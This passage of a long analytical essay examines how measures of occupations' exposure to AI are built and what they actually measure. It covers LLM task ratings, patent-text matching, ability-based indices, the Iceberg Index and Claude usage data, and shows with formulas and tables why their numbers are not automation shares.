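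The results for new job postings are far less stable. All nine models initially showed a decline in more exposed occupations. Once Henseke and colleagues allowed for separate trends in jobs that people can do from home, seven models gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones. Disagreement between raters then made up 98% of the variance. Exposure and the ability to work from home correlate at 0.82 across occupations, so controlling for one leaves little independent variation in the other, and small differences between raters can decide the result. A researcher who used only one of the nine models could have reported a clear positive association or none, depending on the model.

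Disagreement between raters is informative, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. A result that appears with only some raters may reflect the models more than the labour market. Agreement among several raters is more convincing, although they could still share an error.

The formula treats the nine models as a sample from a larger population of raters, but Henseke and colleagues chose them deliberately and say that the interval has no formal interpretation beyond the panel. Running a growth model separately with each rater's figures would reveal more than running it with the average, because the output may be very different at an input of 0.14 than at 0.51.

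### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

Even with a single rater and a fixed set of labels, the score depends on how much a task counts if AI could speed it up only with additional software. Let $\lambda$ be that credit. An occupation's score is then

$$E(\lambda) = e_1 + \lambda e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are again the weighted shares of tasks with the labels E1 and E2. Alpha, beta and zeta correspond to a credit of 0, one half and 1.

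Mouchel and colleagues calculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 when E2 tasks get no credit, half credit or full credit, using the same 2023 GPT-4 labels each time. The total is 5.5 million workers (about 4%) with no credit, 36.2 million (about 28%) with half credit and 74.1 million (about 57%) with full credit.

The increase is uneven. Going from no credit to a quarter only raises the count from 5.5 million to 10.5 million, but going from a quarter to a half raises it to 36.2 million. The cut-off of 0.5 explains much of this jump. With half credit, an occupation in which every task is E2 scores exactly 0.5, and relabelling just one of its tasks as E1 puts it above the line. With a quarter credit, an occupation made up only of E1 and E2 tasks needs

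$$e_1 + 0.25(1 - e_1) > 0.5,$$

so more than a third of its tasks have to be E1. Jobs with many E2 tasks and a few E1 tasks therefore enter the count all at once.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right credit, because it depends on what the index is for. A union that wants to know what its members' employers can do this month might give no credit for exposure that depends on missing software, while a ministry planning ten years of training might give full credit. Henseke and colleagues tried to estimate the credit by comparing how strongly workers' reported use of AI rises with direct exposure and with exposure through software. For eight of the nine models the implied credit ranged from −0.08 to 0.73, with an average of 0.33, and for the ninth it was 2.04. Using these credits instead of one half made almost no difference to how well the index predicted who uses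 AI, so evidence about which workers use AI does little to determine the level of the index.

The credit given to the middle category can also affect how occupations rank. Mouchel and colleagues compared one version of their index with the 2023 scores, using the same credit for both. The rank correlation across occupations is 0.92 when the middle category gets half credit or more, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counts. Rankings look most stable when both measures give credit for this category, which is large and speculative.

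### Scores from 2023 in 2026

Lund and colleagues trace the 2023 scores through studies published between 2024 and 2026 by universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, from November 2026, still uses GPT-4's beta as its main measure of exposure to language models. In a chart comparing beta with its own usage data, Anthropic labels beta as the share of tasks language models "could theoretically perform". But beta is an index rather than a share of tasks, because it gives some tasks half a point.

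Over the same period, AI has become much more capable. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models score about 26% higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, than GPT-4 did when Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings. The percentage refers to points on an index, so it is a poor guide to how many more tasks AI can do. The change is easier to see in the rubrics. Raters in 2023 judged a chatbot, while raters for the 2026 index of Mouchel and colleagues judged an agent that can use office software.

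An old score can understate what AI does now. A task that scored 0 because a chatbot couldn't help with it still has a 0, even if an agent can now finish it alone. A task that got half a point because it needed extra software keeps the half point even after ordinary AI products include that software. New ratings could correct both scores, but they can't raise the score of a task that already has a full point. If AI once halved the time such a task took and now does all of it, the score is still 1. In a job made up entirely of such tasks, the share of tasks automated could rise from zero to 100% without changing the job's exposure score.

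Mouchel and colleagues collected new ratings of every task in O\*NET from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Six of the seven labelled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, when the figure was 13.5%. But all seven labelled far fewer tasks as having exposure that depends on further software or on images, between 12% and 24% compared with 41.4% in 2023.

Whether measured exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on the credit. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations scoring above 0.5. The 2026 figures are simple averages across the seven models.

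| Credit for E2 tasks | GPT-4's labels, 2023 | Seven models' labels, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The count more than doubles with no credit for missing software, but with full credit it falls by about a third, even though the AI system in the newer rubric is far more capable. Mouchel and colleagues changed the raters, the rubric and the rest of the prompt at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate progress in AI. The seven models used as raters are fairly small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and their ratings may understate what the larger systems can do.

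Some occupations' scores changed substantially in a version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to records of how people use Claude. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. If the newer ratings are right, a model that uses the 2023 scores to estimate current capability could underestimate it for paralegals and overestimate it for court reporters.

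### Grounding the ratings in evidence and renewing them

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that ratings used in policy should rest on outside sources instead of what a model happens to have learned. They also want the ratings to leave a record that others can inspect and to undergo regular review. For each task, their system retrieves news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do. The rating model then chooses a label using these sources and information about the occupation, such as how often the work involves talking face to face.

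Grounding the labels in evidence made them much more consistent. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed the label for more than 20% of tasks without evidence and less than 1.6% with it. Human and AI judges also preferred the grounded label in over 72% of the cases where the two methods disagreed, but this is weaker support for grounding. In their November paper, Mouchel and colleagues decline to use the pairwise comparisons they ran during development, because the cases were not randomly selected and such comparisons can't show which labels are correct.

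The November paper tests the evidence and the adjustment to Claude usage separately. With half credit for E2 tasks, the four combinations give these results:

| Version of the 2026 index | Average task score | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, models weighted equally | 0.465 | 69.0 million |
| No evidence, adjusted to usage | 0.377 | 49.9 million |
| Evidence, models weighted equally | 0.311 | 39.0 million |
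| Evidence, adjusted to usage | 0.257 | 30.1 million |

Adding the evidence lowers the level of the index by a third when the models have equal weight. But it doesn't make the index better at distinguishing tasks that people bring to Claude from tasks that they don't, and the versions without evidence do slightly better on one standard measure. It isn't clear which part of the added material lowers the scores, because the versions with evidence also include the occupational information and an instruction to break each task into steps and find the longest one.

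Adjusting the index to match usage lowers its average for a partly mechanical reason. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks show enough Claude use to count, so the target averages just 0.067. The adjusted index is a weighted average of seven models' scores. The models' own averages range from 0.205 to 0.369, so the index cannot average less than 0.205. The fitting procedure gets as close to the target as it can by giving 51% of the weight to the lowest-scoring model. The resulting average of 0.257 therefore largely reflects that model's low scores and does not measure how much work AI can do.

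The news sources used as evidence are in English and mostly cover business and technology, so they document office software far better than machines on farms or building sites. Mouchel and colleagues warn that a low score for physical work may only mean that the sources contain little about it. Also, no outside group of people who know the jobs checked the final labels.

Updating the scores regularly keeps them current, but a new rating can differ from an old one because AI has improved or because the rater has changed. Yin and colleagues, quoted in the Northwestern University article, warn that rerunning an old rubric with a new model introduces bias relative to the original scores. In the British ratings that Henseke and colleagues produced with nine models, average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then 0.29 over three generations of Google's models, while the average from OpenAI's models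 rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. Rerunning the ratings with each new Google model would therefore misleadingly suggest that AI was able to help with less and less.

Mouchel and colleagues plan dated releases, in which the system rates a task again only if the most relevant evidence about it has changed. They keep the old releases so that others can compare them task by task. Because the rating models are open-weight, researchers could also use the same ones for years and let only the evidence change. They couldn't do this with a commercial model once its maker withdrew it. A rise in the scores then couldn't come from a new rater, but it could still come from more press coverage of AI in an occupation.

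## Scores from patent text and from lists of abilities

Task ratings depend on a person or a model judging what AI can do. Patent-text scores avoid that judgment by comparing the wording of patents with that of job tasks. Ability mapping still uses human raters, but they answer questions about 52 general abilities, such as oral comprehension, instead of thousands of tasks. Both methods rank occupations, but neither scale has a zero that means AI can do none of a job, or a unit that corresponds to a share of the work.

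### Matching patent titles to job tasks

The best-known patent score comes from Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020). He defined AI as reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. He compiled 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. For example, a patent titled "Method for diagnosing disease" would yield the pair "diagnose, disease".

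Webb extracted the same kind of pairs from about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* explains, he used a semantic hierarchy of nouns to match pairs with similar meanings, so "diagnose, condition" in a task description can match "diagnose, disease" in a patent title. Each pair in a task then gets a number $f_p$, the percentage of all pairs in AI patent titles that match it. An occupation's raw score is the weighted average over all the pairs in its tasks:

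$$W = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sum_{p \in k} f_p}{\sum_k w_k n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of pairs in task $k$. The weight $w_k$ combines O\*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant the task is.

Suppose a doctor has only two tasks, with equal weights. One is "interpret test results and diagnose diseases", which contains two pairs. If 0.6% of the pairs in AI patent titles match the first and 1.4% match the second, the task averages 1.0. The other task, "greet patients", has one pair, which matches 0.1%. The doctor's raw score is

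$$W = \frac{0.6 + 1.4 + 0.1}{3} = 0.7.$$

Webb's last step is to convert raw scores to percentiles. If 80% of jobs have a raw score below 0.7, the doctor gets 80.

### What a score of 80 means

The doctor's tasks overlap more with AI patents than those of 80% of jobs do. The raw score behind that rank, 0.7, is a percentage of the word pairs in patent titles, not of the doctor's work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports a mean raw score of 0.42 and a maximum of 1.49. Neither the raw scores nor the percentiles are automation shares, so it doesn't follow from them that AI can do at most 1.5% of any job, or that it can do 80% of the doctor's.

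The score also doesn't measure general improvement in AI. Because $f_p$ is a fraction of AI patents, every raw score stays the same if inventors file twice as many patents of every kind. Ranking the scores as percentiles removes any remaining information about their level. Webb scored exposure to robots and to software in the same way. Across the 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues compared, the average percentile is 49 for robots, 51 for software and 55 for AI. These averages don't show which technology can do the most work, because percentiles always average about 50.

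A low raw score also does not show that a technology does not affect a job. RAND (2023), a US research organisation with its own patent measure, found that by 1989 every US occupation had some exposure to technology patents, and by 2020 nearly all had some exposure to patents involving AI. Nearly every occupation therefore shares some wording with patents, even occupations such as roofers' helpers, in which the 2023 raters found no task that a language model could speed up. RAND also found that patent exposure was highest among tasks that workers do less often, so a patent score that gave every task equal weight would tend to exaggerate how much of the working week the patents relate to.

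### Robots, software and unpatented AI

Webb tested his method on technologies whose effects had already appeared. He scored occupations for exposure to robots and software and compared the scores with changes in US employment and wages between 1980 and 2010. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was associated with falls of 9% to 18% in an occupation's share of employment within its industry and 8% to 14% in wages. For software, the falls were 7% to 11% in employment share and 2% to 6% in wages.

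This gives the patent method a record of identifying jobs that later declined, which the 2023 task ratings lacked when they came out. But the result links a difference in rank to a difference in employment, and doesn't show how many tasks robots took over in occupations at the 75th percentile. The 75th percentile for AI may also represent much more or much less automation than the 75th percentile for robots. Webb's forecasts for AI assume that the historical pattern of substitution will continue.

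Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) used language models and other text-analysis methods to build measures of technology exposure covering almost two centuries. They found that technological progress in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations with higher pay, higher educational requirements and a larger share of women. This finding also concerns relative demand for occupations and doesn't show what fraction of workers' tasks machines did.

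Patents are also an uneven record of what AI can do. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* points out that many products built on language models are difficult to patent, while robots and scientific instruments are better suited to patenting. The two occupations with the highest AI scores in its version of Webb's data are wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians. A general-purpose chatbot may help with thousands of tasks that no patent title mentions. Inventors can also patent a method of diagnosing disease that works badly or that no hospital buys, and its title adds as much to the doctor's score as it would if the method worked well and hospitals used it.

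Brookings nevertheless presents the method as showing "in precise, objective terms what AI can or may soon be capable of". The matching is objective in that anyone who runs it on the same texts gets the same scores. But a patent's title describes what the invention is meant to do, and the procedure doesn't check whether the invention can do it.

### Linking AI applications to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans created the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). They described the method again in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), which adapts it to language models.

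The score starts from ten applications of AI on which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected data about progress:

- abstract strategy games and real-time video games
- image recognition, image generation and answering questions about images
- reading comprehension, language modelling and translation
- speech recognition and recognising instruments in music

O\*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, from inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness. To link these abilities to AI applications, Felten and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For each application, 200 people judged whether it could be used for each ability.

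If $x_{ij}$ is the resulting relatedness of application $i$ to ability $j$, the exposure of the ability is the sum over the ten applications:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}.$$

An occupation's score is then a weighted average over its abilities,

$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} I_{jk}},$$

where $L_{jk}$ and $I_{jk}$ are O\*NET's ratings of the prevalence and importance of ability $j$ in occupation $k$.

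These formulas don't measure how well AI performs. Speech recognition is as closely related to oral comprehension when it gets half the words wrong as when it gets them all right. Every application also has the same weight, so the two kinds of game together count twice as much as language modelling. The survey asked about one ability at a time, while most tasks need several at once. Genetic counsellors have the highest score on the original index. Their work draws heavily on abilities that people associate with AI, but the score doesn't show that AI can do tasks such as explaining a test result to a worried family.

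### Why the scores centre on zero

Felten and colleagues standardise the finished scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. This removes the scores' original mean and spread. In an example with only two abilities, oral comprehension has an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 2. Oral comprehension gets 75%, 50% and 25% of the weight in three jobs, and arm-hand steadiness gets the rest, so the jobs' raw scores are 5, 4 and 3. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, which gives standardised scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

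If AI becomes twice as useful for both abilities and raters therefore double every relatedness score, the raw scores rise to 10, 8 and 6. The mean and standard deviation also double, so the standardised scores are still 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

A score of 0 therefore means average exposure, and a negative score means below-average exposure. Neither means that AI has no bearing on the job or makes the work harder to automate. The actual scores run from −2.67 to 1.53. A growth model can't use these scores as inputs without outside evidence of how exposed the average job is.

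For the language-model version, Felten and colleagues multiply each $x_{ij}$ by a weight of 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine applications. The new scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, but the top of the ranking changes a great deal. Telemarketers come first in the new ranking, 14 of the top 20 occupations are kinds of university or college teacher, and only four occupations are in the top 20 of both versions. Many white-collar jobs presumably have very similar scores, so a small change can reorder them. Either version can be used to check whether office work ranks above manual work, but a list of the "most exposed" jobs depends on the version used.

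*AI exposure DAIOE* describes an extension that tracks AI progress. The DAIOE index takes the best results on AI benchmarks each year, maps the improvements to the 52 abilities, and adds up the annual changes since 2010. It also lowers the scores of jobs that depend on social skills. An occupation's score can grow over time, but the page describes it as a measure of AI's potential applicability, "not adoption or automation probabilities". A ten-point gain on a benchmark may or may not make an application reliable enough to replace a worker.

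### Replacement, help and the IMF's adjustment

Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to avoid taking a position on whether AI substitutes for workers or augments them. They use telemarketers as an example. Software could listen to a customer's answers and suggest replies to the person making the call, or a bot could make the call itself. Both cases involve the same abilities, so the score is the same.

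The AIOE contains no tasks, and nobody who contributed to it judged whether AI could perform one. Some users of the score still describe it in terms of tasks. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word*, introduce it by saying that a worker is more exposed the more of an occupation's tasks AI can perform.

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to separate the two possibilities in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) by adding an index of "potential complementarity" to the AIOE. The index uses O\*NET data on working conditions and on the preparation a job requires. Jobs score higher if, for example, they involve responsibility for other people, serious consequences of error, or a lot of face-to-face communication. The higher a job's complementarity, the more the adjusted measure lowers its exposure. Judges and telemarketers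 both have high AIOE scores, but society is more likely to insist on a human judge than on a human telemarketer.

Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) used this approach in the IMF's *Gen-AI*. In figures that have been widely quoted, they estimated that about 40% of jobs worldwide are highly exposed. The share is about 60% in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. In advanced economies, 27% of jobs are highly exposed with high complementarity, where AI is more likely to help workers, and 33% are highly exposed with low complementarity, where it is more likely to replace them.

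An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so about half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition. In advanced economies, 60% of workers are in the upper half of the ranking, compared with 26% in low-income countries, where many people farm. If AI's capabilities doubled but the order of occupations stayed the same, these percentages would not change. The split by complementarity also uses a median, and it assumes that today's working conditions predict where people will keep control. The 33% is therefore the share of workers whose occupations rank high on exposure and low on complementarity, and it doesn't measure the fraction of work that AI could take over.

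### The Iceberg Index and its 11.7%

*The Iceberg Index*, from a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has a more meaningful unit, the share of wages that pays for skills AI systems can perform. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimate this share from the skills that O\*NET lists for 923 occupations. The denominator is close to the one a growth model needs, because a growth model also weights work by its economic value.

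Chopra and colleagues count a skill as automatable if "tools exist that language models can use to perform relevant tasks". They catalogued more than 13,000 such tools, including software connectors for language models and workflow products from the automation company Zapier. They then used a language model to infer which skills each tool covers from its description. They gave the model 600 occupations as examples, kept 300 for checking, and reviewed the results by hand. For each occupation, the index combines the automatability, importance and prevalence of each skill into a value between 0 and 100%.

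The result is 11.7% of wage value across the US labour market, or about \$1.2 trillion. Chopra and colleagues contrast this with a "Surface Index" of 2.2%, or \$211 billion, which covers only the 1.9 million workers in technology occupations. They calculate the 2.2% from the same overlap of skills and tools, though they often describe it as visible AI adoption. The two figures differ in which occupations they include, and neither measures how much work AI does now.

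The 11.7% may overestimate what the catalogued tools could do in practice and still underestimate what all AI could do. Chopra and colleagues call it "maximum technical exposure", because a skill counts once AI has demonstrated it in at least one context. A tool that processes invoices for a retailer may be counted as able to process documents in a hospital, where the documents and the consequences of mistakes are different. They acknowledge that assuming skills transfer in this way gives an upper bound. But they also leave out physical robots, and they count only tools already in production, which is why they call the estimates conservative elsewhere in the paper.

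The paper reports two checks against outside data, but neither tests this level. In the first, 85% of common career moves are between occupations that the method identifies as similar, which supports its description of jobs but has nothing to do with AI. For the second, the paper sorts states into three groups by the Surface Index and again by how much their residents use Claude. 69% of states fall into the same group both times, compared with about a third by chance if the groups were equally large. This suggests that states with more technology workers use Claude more, which would be equally true if the correct national figure were 1% or 10%. The second check also concerns only the 2.2%, while most of the 11.7% comes from administrative, financial and professional work.

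MIT's *The Iceberg Index: Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a score of 12% means an overlap with skills representing 12% of an occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs". It says a high score cannot be interpreted as automation, because automation also depends on economic, regulatory and organisational factors that the index does not model.

Press reports turned the share of wages into a share of workers. The headline of *MIT report* (Smith, 2025), in the business magazine Fortune, says AI can "already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". TechSpot's *MIT study says agentic AI can already replace 11% of the US workforce* makes the same change, and Gizmodo wrote that AI was "already capable of replacing 11.7% of existing U.S. labor".

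The same share of wages can correspond to very different numbers of workers. In an economy of 100 workers, the score would be 12% if AI overlapped with 12% of everyone's job. It would also be 12% if AI overlapped with the entire jobs of six workers who each earned twice the average wage, and with no part of anyone else's job.

Smith tells readers that the figure isn't a forecast of job losses. But his article also says the research focuses on work that AI can do at a cost competitive with or below that of human labour. Chopra and colleagues don't compare wages with the price of running the tools. They use wages in their index to measure the value of the exposed skills. The article also applies the number 151 million to the exposed work, but that is the size of the whole workforce in the simulation.

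### Comparing the scales

Most of the ranges below come from a comparison by Eloundou and colleagues. The raw patent scores and the 2021 AIOE come from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, which matched a slightly different set of occupations.

| Measure | Lowest | Mean | Highest | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, AI, percentile | 1 | 54.5 | 100 | Rank by overlap with AI patents |
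| Webb, AI, raw | 0 | 0.42 | 1.49 | Average percentage of patent word pairs that match |
| Felten and colleagues, 2018 version | 1.42 | 3.56 | 6.54 | Points on an index of abilities |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | −2.67 | 0.04 | 1.53 | Standard deviations from the average job |
| Suitability for machine learning | 2.60 | 2.99 | 3.55 | Points on a rating scale |
| Frey and Osborne | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Probability that machines can do the whole job |
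| Eloundou and colleagues, beta, human raters | 0 | 0.29 | 0.84 | Share of tasks, with half credit for some |

The level of one measure can't confirm the level of another. A mean of 54.5 follows from using percentiles, and a mean of 0.50 is the average of probabilities that are mostly either very high or very low, so their similarity isn't evidence that about half of something is exposed. Converting all the measures to a common scale doesn't help. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* standardises five measures, including its own, and averages the results to advise students. This is reasonable for choosing between occupations, but the average, like the AIOE, has no natural zero.

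The measures also disagree about the order of jobs. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three of them across 773 occupations and with an index of how much cognitive ability each job requires:

| Correlation with | AIOE | GPT-4 task ratings | Webb's patent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 task ratings | 0.86 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Cognitive ability index | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

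Task ratings and ability mapping rank occupations similarly despite their different methods. The patent score is almost unrelated to either, so two studies that find falling employment in "AI-exposed" occupations may be about quite different occupations if they use different scores.

The correlation of 0.86 seems to contradict Eloundou and colleagues, who reported that their ratings were mostly uncorrelated with the ability scores of Felten and colleagues. But their result comes from a regression in which the ability score added little once several other measures were held constant, including Webb's scores and how much routine manual work a job involves. Eloundou and colleagues also used the 2018 version of the ability score, while Rai used the 2021 version.

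In the same regression, going from the lowest rank to the highest on Webb's robot score is associated with a fall of about 0.37 in GPT-4's rating of a job's exposure to language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same move is associated with a rise of about 0.11 for the software score and only 0.08 for the AI score. A low robot score is therefore a better guide to a job's exposure to language models than a high AI score.

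### Do the scores measure AI?

Rai concludes that the AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings are largely new labels for how cognitive a job is. Both also correlate negatively with an index of manual ability, at −0.91 for the AIOE and −0.83 for the GPT-4 ratings. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in occupations' exposure to the different AI applications behind the AIOE, which would explain why Felten and colleagues could drop nine of their ten applications and get nearly the same scores.

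The relabelling can change a study's findings. Jobs with higher AIOE scores or GPT-4 ratings tend to pay more, but when Rai compares jobs with similar cognitive content, the higher-scoring ones tend to pay less. Controlling for how routine a job is makes little difference. The modest association between pay and Webb's score keeps its sign under both controls.

Some correlation with the cognitive index is to be expected, because language models do cognitive work and a good measure of exposure to them should be higher for cognitive jobs. For the AIOE, some of the correlation is also built in, because the score is an average over abilities. The GPT-4 ratings have a correlation of 0.70 with the index, so the index accounts for about half of their variation. The other half may include real information about AI.

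The result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how much AI can do, because an index of cognitive ability would have ranked occupations in much the same way in 1990, when no AI system could reliably draft a letter or translate a contract. Such a ranking can't show how far automation has come since then, or how far it could go with more computing power.

Rai's criticism does not apply to Webb's score, which is uncorrelated with cognitive content. But random numbers would also be uncorrelated with it, so this does not show that the score is valid. Rai acknowledges that the patent score's validity is untested. Webb's evidence supports the method for robots and software, two older technologies that inventors patented heavily. It does not show whether the method works for language models, whose uses often never appear in a patent.

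## Usage data from AI conversations and surveys

Unlike patents, AI companies' usage records show what people ask language models to do. Anthropic publishes data from such records in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude. A task appears in these data because someone brought it to Claude, so researchers don't have to guess whether people would use AI for it. But the data leave out work that people do without Claude, and calculating the share of tasks automated requires knowing how much of that work there is.

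### Sorting conversations into tasks

Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, for the index's January report. Both samples come from one week in November 2025. An observation is a whole conversation in the app data but a single request and its reply in the API data, because API requests contain nothing that links them to earlier ones.

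Software then matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), the software represents conversations and task descriptions as points in a mathematical space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and picks the nearest task. Claude also answers questions about the anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, coursework or something personal. In November 2025, 46% of app conversations were about work, 19% about coursework and 35% about personal matters. 74% of API records were about work.

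A conversation can count towards a job that the user doesn't have. Tasks from teaching and library jobs made up about 15% of app conversations, more than any other group except computing. Most of these conversations were about coursework or preparing teaching materials, so a student's homework question may be counted under a teacher's task.

Use is heavily concentrated in a few tasks. More than 3,000 tasks appear in the app data, but the ten most common account for 24% of conversations. Correcting software errors alone accounts for 6% of app conversations and 10% of API records.

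Usage data also depends on when the conversations are sampled. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in November will therefore understate how common preparing tax returns is as a use of AI over the whole year. Anthropic has since begun sampling conversations every day.

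### Automation and augmentation

Claude also sorts conversations into five patterns, which Anthropic combines into two groups.

| Group | Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user gives feedback as needed |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together |
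| Augmentation | Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation |
| Augmentation | Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work |

The automated share of conversations in the app rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Augmentation made up 52% of conversations in November, and the remaining 3% fitted neither group. About three quarters of API records that month were automated.

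Anthropic suggests that the fall in the autumn of 2025 may have happened because new features, such as file creation and a memory of earlier conversations, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. The fall doesn't mean that Claude could do less. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model for the classification, although it says that such changes usually have modest effects. How people work with Claude also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's June report, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, but the median session has a single human prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent.

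The labels describe only what happens inside a conversation. If someone asks Claude to translate a paragraph and then spends ten minutes correcting the result elsewhere, the conversation is still labeled automated. In the API data, a long exchange may look like several separate instructions. The 45% is also a share of conversations with Claude, not of all the times that people or machines did the work.

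### The denominator problem

The denominator of a task's automation share includes every time the task is performed, even when people complete it without AI. The Economic Index uses conversations as its denominator, so its results can be far from automation shares.

| | Correcting software errors | Answering customer e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Times someone or something does the task each week | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
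| Conversations with AI about it | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of all AI conversations | 60% | 40% |
| Share of these conversations that are automated | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all performances that AI does | 15% | 1% |

The last row assumes that each conversation deals with one error or e-mail and that nobody has to redo the automated work. E-mails account for 40% of conversations, but AI answers only 1% of e-mails. Half of all conversations are automated, yet AI does about 2.3% of the work if every performance of a task counts equally.

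If people used AI twice as often for both tasks, the automation shares would double to 30% and 2%, but the first task would still account for 60% of conversations and the second for 40%. If correcting one error took three conversations instead of one, the same 60,000 conversations would cover only 20,000 errors. The automation share for that task would be 5%, but its share of conversations would still be 60%.

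Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, express the problem as a formula. Let $\omega_t$ be task $t$'s share of all work, $a_t$ the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and $n_t$ the number of conversations it takes. The task's share of conversations is then

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t a_t n_t}{\sum_s \omega_s a_s n_s}.$$

A task can have a large $c_t$ because it is common, because many of the people who do it use AI, or because it takes many conversations. The logs alone can't separate these three explanations. If every task took the same number of conversations, a researcher could recover the adoption rate from outside data on how common the task is and on the average adoption rate $a$:

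$$a_t = a\,\frac{c_t}{\omega_t}.$$

If average adoption is 20%, a task that makes up 6% of conversations and 2% of work has an adoption rate of 60%. If the same task makes up 12% of work, its adoption rate is 10%. Even the adoption rate, $a_t$, isn't an automation share, because it counts everyone who uses AI for the task, including people who use it rarely or don't hand the task over to it.

### How observed exposure works

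Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic use the Economic Index to build a score for each occupation, which they call observed exposure. They combine app and API data from August and November 2025. If several O\*NET tasks are very similar in meaning, they split the conversations between them. In the notation of this section, the formula that Mouchel and colleagues give for a task's score is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[u_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times h_i.$$

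Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The first requires at least 100 work-related observations of the task, or about 0.0025% of traffic. The second requires a beta of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, so the task must have passed the time-halving test with or without extra software. The factor $h_i$ is 0.5 if all the use is augmentation and 1 if it is all automation. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time workers spend on each.

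The first condition makes a small amount of use count as much as a very large amount. A task with 100 observations gets the same score as one with 100,000 if the mix of automation and augmentation is the same. The formula also doesn't include how often people do the task without Claude. Both tasks in the invented example would pass the usage threshold. If they had also passed the time-halving test, each would score 0.75, although AI does 15% of one and 1% of the other.

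Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge making judgment calls at every step, including how much more weight to give automated use than collaborative use. They report that these choices hardly change the ranking of occupations. But the choices do change the scores themselves, since counting only automated use would lower the score of every task that people also do together with Claude.

### Programmers at 75% and cooks at zero

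Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. This doesn't mean that Claude does 75% of programming, or that 75% of programmers use it. Suppose that $h_i$ rises in proportion to the automated share of use. If $m$ is the share of working time in tasks that meet both conditions, and $p$ is the average automated share of Claude use on those tasks, the occupation's score is

$$R = m\,(0.5 + 0.5p).$$

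Many combinations give the same score. Programmers would score 75% if tasks taking up three quarters of their time met both conditions and all Claude use on them was automated, or if every task met the conditions and half the use was automated. The table shows the possible ranges for programmers and for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, which score 33%.

| | Observed exposure, $R$ | Time in tasks that count, $m$ | Counting only automated use, $mp$ |
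|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | 75–100% | 50–75% |
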